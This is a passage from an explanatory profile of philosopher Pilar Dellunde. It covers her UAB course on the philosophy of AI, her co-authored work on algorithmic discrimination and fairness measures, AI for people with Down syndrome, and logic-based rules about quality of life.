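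Four years later the course had changed a good deal, as a comparison with UAB's *Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) shows.

| | 2019–20 | 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | Algorithmic biases, taught with deep learning | Ethical, social and epistemological challenges of machine learning |
| Gender | Not a listed topic | "Gender perspective in AI" |
| Robots | Ethics and social robotics | Roboethics |
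| Logic | Five named logics | Knowledge representation, natural language and explainability |
| New readings on ethics | – | Two books by the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, on the ethics of AI and of robots |
| Methods | Logic exercises, science fiction | Case studies, group challenges, science fiction, role-playing games |
| Main assessment | Two tests (80%) and the workshop (20%) | Average of the eight best weekly activities |

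The change in assessment may matter more than the new topics. In 2019–20 students had to learn some non-classical logic to do well, because one of the two tests covered it. By 2023–24 students on the normal route had no such test and spent much of their time reasoning about cases. The logic textbooks were still on the reading list, but Torras's novel was not.

Most of this happened between 2020 and 2022. UAB's *Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) lists the same topics and readings as the year before. UAB's *Filosofia de la intel·ligència artificial* (2022) includes gender, roboethics and role-play. Vicent Costa, her co-author on the painting classifier, taught the course with her that year, and students also did a project in applied philosophy, for which they could draft a code of ethics. The course began in the autumn of 2022, so ChatGPT, which came out that November, is unlikely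 to have prompted the new topics. The end of AppPhil in 2021 fits the dates better, but timing is the only evidence in either case.

Dellunde no longer runs the course. UAB's *Filosofia de la Intel·ligència Artificial* (2025) lists Jordi Vallverdú as the lecturer. He kept the textbooks on modal logic and vagueness, and added a module on large language models and an essay that students write with ChatGPT. The latest guide, UAB's *Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), covers 2026–27 and lists Oscar Castro and David Casacuberta, who was on the AppPhil team with Vallverdú. The new syllabus includes value alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in line with human values, and the textbooks on modal logic and vagueness are no longer on the reading list.

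## What does she argue about discrimination, disability and care?

In *Cerrando una brecha* ("Bridging a gap"), a 2023 article on algorithmic discrimination, Dellunde, Oriol Pujol and Jordi Vitrià argue that no single formula can settle whether an automated decision is fair. Pujol and Vitrià are professors of computer science at the Universitat de Barcelona. All three state that they contributed equally, so readers cannot separate her views from theirs. She also wrote her publications on disability with others, and most concern a questionnaire that Catalan social services use to assess people's quality of life.

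### The gap between philosophy and computer science

The gap in the title is between philosophy and computer science. According to Dellunde and colleagues, philosophers who write about the power of data often pay little attention to how algorithms work or to the people involved in the decisions. Computer scientists tend to ask the humanities for a precise, universal definition of fairness that they can program. A 2021 survey of bias in machine learning by Ninareh Mehrabi and others lists finding such a definition first among the field's challenges. Dellunde, Pujol and Vitrià reply that the meaning of fairness depends on the context and the historical moment, so mathematics alone can't capture it.

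They still want a definition of discrimination that both disciplines can use, and they take one from the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen. Somewhat simplified, X discriminates against a person if:

- X treats that person worse than somebody else;
- X does so because X believes that the person belongs to a certain group and the other doesn't;
- membership of the group matters in many areas of social life, as it does for women or immigrants;
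- such acts make the group's members worse off, or would if they were common, or X acts out of hostility or a belief that the group is inferior.

Unlike the usual definition of algorithmic discrimination, this one doesn't require the disadvantage to be unjustified. Taxes that take more from richer people count as discrimination because they treat those people worse, but they may be fair. An engineer and a philosopher can therefore agree that a system discriminates before they agree on whether the discrimination is justified.

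The definition also covers errors, so a man can suffer discrimination against women if a database wrongly lists him as female. But it doesn't cover indirect discrimination. Suppose a bank's program never receives an applicant's sex but marks down part-time workers, most of whom are women. The program puts women at a disadvantage without treating anyone worse for being a woman. Dellunde and colleagues acknowledge that indirect discrimination is among the hardest kinds to detect in AI systems, but leave it aside because they didn't aim to be exhaustive. This is a large omission, though some of the measures they discuss later can reveal such effects.

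### A thermostat and a trained system

Dellunde and colleagues ask whether a thermostat discriminates against people who feel the cold more than its designer expected. They use the question to separate easy cases from hard ones. The thermostat is an easy case because anyone who objects to it can trace the problem to a design decision, the temperature range, and change it. A program that applies written rules for welfare benefits is also an easy case, because the critic either disagrees with a rule or has found a programmer's mistake.

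A system that learns from data has no such rule for a critic to find. To analyse it, the article uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means treating something as if it had beliefs and goals in order to understand its behaviour. The definition of discrimination requires an X with beliefs, and the stance allows it to be applied to the system without anyone having to think that the system has a mind.

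Bias can enter such a system at several points:

- **Data.** The data may leave out some groups or measure something badly. They may also be an accurate record of an unjust world.
- **Target.** Engineers have to give the learning algorithm a number to optimise, and this often matches the real aim only roughly. An employer who wants good staff might train a program to predict promotions, for example, and reproduce the prejudices of past managers.
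- **Assumptions.** Every learning method relies on assumptions to get from past cases to new ones.
- **Use.** A court might take a model that predicts reoffending and use it to decide the length of a sentence.
- **Feedback.** A recommendation system influences what people choose, and their choices become its next training data.

The article also separates prediction from decision. For example, if the designers of a program that screens for a serious infectious disease only minimise the number of errors, they treat a missed case as no worse than a false alarm. But a missed patient goes untreated and may infect others, while a healthy person with a false alarm can have a second test. A clinic may reasonably accept many false alarms at the first stage, so nobody can judge the program without knowing what happens after its prediction.

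### Can fairness be measured?

The article's main example is a program that selects job applicants and may be biased by sex. One can ask whether it selects men and women at the same rate (independence), whether the men and women it selects are equally likely to be qualified (sufficiency), and whether qualified men and women are equally likely to be selected (separation).

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of the men but only 20 of the women are qualified, perhaps because few women could get the training. Program A hires exactly the qualified applicants. Program B hires 35 men, all qualified, and 35 women, including all 20 who are qualified.

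| Measure | A: men | A: women | B: men | B: women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants hired | 50% | 20% | 35% | 35% |
| Hires who are qualified | 100% | 100% | 100% | 57% |
| Qualified applicants hired | 100% | 100% | 70% | 100% |

Program A fails the first test and B fails the other two. No program that hires any qualified applicants could pass all three. In each group, the fraction of applicants who are both qualified and hired equals the hiring rate multiplied by the qualified share of hires. It also equals the qualified share of applicants multiplied by a qualified applicant's chance of being hired. If the hiring rate, the qualified share of hires and a qualified applicant's chance were all the same for men and women, the qualified share of applicants would have to be the same too, but it is 50% for men and 20% for women.

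Dellunde and colleagues conclude that discrimination isn't an optimisation problem with a single solution, and that people must choose a measure to suit their purpose. An employer who wants to correct a structural injustice has reason to equalise hiring rates. An employer who believes there is no such injustice should use one of the other two measures. A different approach compares individuals, so that similar applicants get similar results, but somebody has to decide what makes two applicants similar.

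The article presents the opposing view that better mathematics can remove much of the conflict. In 2023, Drago Plečko and Elias Bareinboim proposed studying the causes behind the statistics. For example, sex might affect who gets a warehouse job through a strength requirement and also through a manager's prejudice. If the employer can show that the strength requirement is a "business necessity", one can allow its effect and forbid the effect of the prejudice. Dellunde, Pujol and Vitrià find this promising and accept that it may reconcile independence with sufficiency. However, somebody still has to decide what counts as a necessity, and no formula can do that. They add that nobody has yet shown causal methods to work on a large scale.

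They also point out that measures miss discrimination that builds up from many small acts, and that detecting it may take interviews and other qualitative research. This is probably the best argument against relying on measurement alone, because it applies even to well-chosen measures.

The article is less convincing on the law. It links equal hiring rates to direct discrimination and the other two measures to indirect discrimination, but lawyers commonly use a gap in hiring rates as evidence of indirect discrimination. The legal categories may be part of the problem. Capellà Ricart (2024), in *Discriminación algorítmica*, also from the UAB, argues that European law's division into direct and indirect discrimination is inadequate for algorithms.

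### What the article asks of engineers, philosophers and lawmakers

Dellunde and colleagues say engineers should check a system's accuracy, effectiveness and discriminatory effects. Their strictest demand is that engineers use machine learning for decisions about people only if no ordinary program would do. A bank with workable written rules for loans would then have no justification for training a model. This principle is cautious, but it could rule out a model that is fairer than the rules. Dellunde and colleagues partly allow for this, since they also want any account of legitimate use to consider the consequences of not using AI.

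They ask philosophers to look at how engineers build and use particular systems rather than rely on a single definition. They make no direct demands on lawmakers but raise two problems for them. Companies can now sort people into groups that no law protects because the groups exist only in the companies' profiles. Models can also use arbitrary facts. In a loan decision, salary is a legitimate consideration and gender is a protected one, but a model might also use the number of lifts in the applicant's building. They ask when it is ethical to use such a fact but don't answer.

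The three authors say little about general AI. When they submitted the article in March 2023, they thought technologists would rarely set out to build a universal system, except perhaps at large technology companies. General-purpose chatbots have since made this look dated. The article's method works best for a system with one purpose. When thousands of employers use the same chatbot to sort applications, its developer can't choose the right measure of fairness for each of them, so more of the responsibility falls on the employers.

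Dellunde, Pujol and Vitrià don't discuss human extinction or other catastrophic risks from AI. Ariel Guersenzvaig and David Casacuberta, who edited the section of the journal Daimon (2023) where the article appeared, described popular philosophical writing about existential risk as apocalyptic and thought it drew attention away from present problems. Publishing in their section doesn't commit Dellunde to that view.

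### AI for people with Down syndrome

In *A social approach to artificial intelligence systems for people with Down syndrome*, Dellunde i Clavé and Moyà-Köhler (2025) reviewed 47 peer-reviewed studies of such systems published between 2014 and 2024. They selected the studies from four major databases and followed PRISMA 2020, a set of guidelines for reporting how reviewers find and choose studies.

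Most of the systems used deep learning or intelligent robots, mainly for education, communication, emotional regulation, mobility and employment. Few of the research teams had involved people with Down syndrome in the design, and few systems had reached everyday use. Dellunde i Clavé and Moyà-Köhler recommend a more participatory, rights-based approach, which they call essential for the technology to support autonomy and inclusion.

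The review shows that participation is rare, but gives weaker evidence that it makes systems work better. It is qualitative, so it doesn't calculate average effects, and there were few participatory projects to compare with the rest. The case for participation rests at least partly on the principle that people should have a say in technology meant for them. The review also leaves out commercial products that nobody has studied in a peer-reviewed publication.

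The "social approach" in the title reflects a change in how specialists understand disability. In *Neuro-Symbolic AI Approaches for the Study of the GENCAT Quality of Life Scale*, Costa and Dellunde (2025) explain that the main American association in the field used to define intellectual disability as a fixed trait of the individual, but now defines it as an interaction between a person's skills and the support around them.

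This changes what a designer tries to fix. Suppose strangers find it hard to understand a young woman's speech. A designer who sees the problem in her might build a program to train her pronunciation, while one who looks at the interaction might build a program that recognises her speech as it is and repeats it clearly to the listener. A scoping review, *Emerging digital technologies to improve health outcomes in people with intellectual disability*, includes an app of the second kind, which caregivers of children and young people with Down syndrome rated highly. Participatory designers would also ask the young people themselves, who might like the app in a shop and hate it among friends.

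### Logical rules about quality of life

Dellunde's other work on disability uses the GENCAT scale, a questionnaire that Verdugo Alonso, Arias Martínez and colleagues published in *Escala GENCAT* (2008). Staff answer 69 questions about each person who uses their service. The answers give scores for eight dimensions: emotional well-being, interpersonal relations, material well-being, personal development, physical well-being, self-determination, social inclusion and rights.

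Dellunde was studying this scale by 2011, well before AppPhil. Her first paper on it, with Eva Armengol and a third author, used 90 records. A 2017 study with Armengol and Àngel García-Cerdaña used 5,158 records and produced rules such as "if self-determination is medium or high, quality of life is never low". The researchers also interviewed practitioners with decades of experience, whose rules sometimes contradicted the machine-learned ones. According to Costa and Dellunde, this conflict motivated the 2024 article on belief merging.

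In one of their examples, four practitioners assess the same person. One thinks that quality of life can't be better than low unless physical well-being is high or better. Two others rate both physical well-being and quality of life as medium, and the fourth holds a view compatible with theirs. The merged assessment rates physical well-being as medium and quality of life as low or medium, leaving the disagreement about quality of life unresolved.

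Two further papers from 2024 use neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit logical rules. In one, *Neurosymbolic AI for Studying the Quality of Life's Dimensions*, Costa, Dellunde and Fraile-Parra (2024) took records of 6,104 people from the Catalan social services and sorted the scores for each of eight dimensions of quality of life into five levels, from very low to very high. They then trained networks to predict the level of one dimension from the other seven.

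They used logic explained networks, a type that Ciravegna, Barbiero and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Logic Explained Networks*, in a version from Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2021), in *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks*. The rules come out of the network in four steps:

1. The researchers give the network statements that a person can understand, such as "self-determination is very low", each marked true or false. Seven dimensions with five levels make 35 statements.
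2. Training improves the predictions and also penalises the network for spreading its attention over many statements, so that it comes to rely on a few.
3. For individual cases at the level in question, the program lists which of those few statements are true and which are false, and joins them with "and".
4. It joins the most frequent of these lists with "or", which gives one rule for the whole level.

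The rule for very low interpersonal relations has a single list:

self-determination very low ∧ emotional well-being low ∧ material well-being low ∧ personal development low ∧ physical well-being medium ∧ social inclusion medium

Its explanation accuracy, a measure of how well the rule identifies the right people without the network's help, was 0.911. The average was 0.775, ranging from 0.727 for the "low" rules to 0.875 for the "very high" ones. These figures are hard to judge because Costa and colleagues don't report how common each level is. For example, if accuracy means the share of people classified correctly, and 5% of people have very low interpersonal relations, a rule that applied to no one would score 0.95.

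The other 2024 paper, with Diego Fraile-Parra as first author, applied the method to the overall level of quality of life. That level is calculated from the eight dimensions, so the resulting rules partly reproduce the scoring system. The paper's more practical proposal is to cut the questionnaire from 69 questions to 23, which would save staff a lot of time.

Correlations are a reasonable basis for shortening a questionnaire, since a question adds little if the other answers already predict its result. They could also help staff spot unusual records to check. But they don't justify decisions about what support to give. The rule for very high self-determination includes the condition that physical well-being is not high, but this doesn't show that good health makes people less independent. Nor does the first rule show that giving people more choice would bring them friends. Dellunde had argued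 more generally with Pujol and Vitrià a year earlier that an accurate prediction isn't necessarily a good basis for a decision.

A readable rule is useful only if people read it correctly. Costa and Dellunde's 2025 overview gives a formula for medium emotional well-being that includes the condition that rights are not low, but its English translation says "rights are low". A practitioner who relied on the English would get that condition backwards.

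The rules describe how staff assess people, which may differ from how those people see their own lives. Costa and colleagues planned to discuss the rules with experts and practitioners, but don't mention including the people the records describe. This is a serious omission by the standard Dellunde set with Moyà-Köhler a year later.

### Robots in nursing homes

Dellunde was an investigator on Miquel Domènech's nursing-home project, which ran until August 2026. The Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona lists five investigators under him and four collaborators, including Moyà-Köhler, but does not give their individual tasks, so Dellunde's contribution is unclear. The review of AI for people with Down syndrome may have grown out of this collaboration, since it appeared two years into the project and covers many robots.
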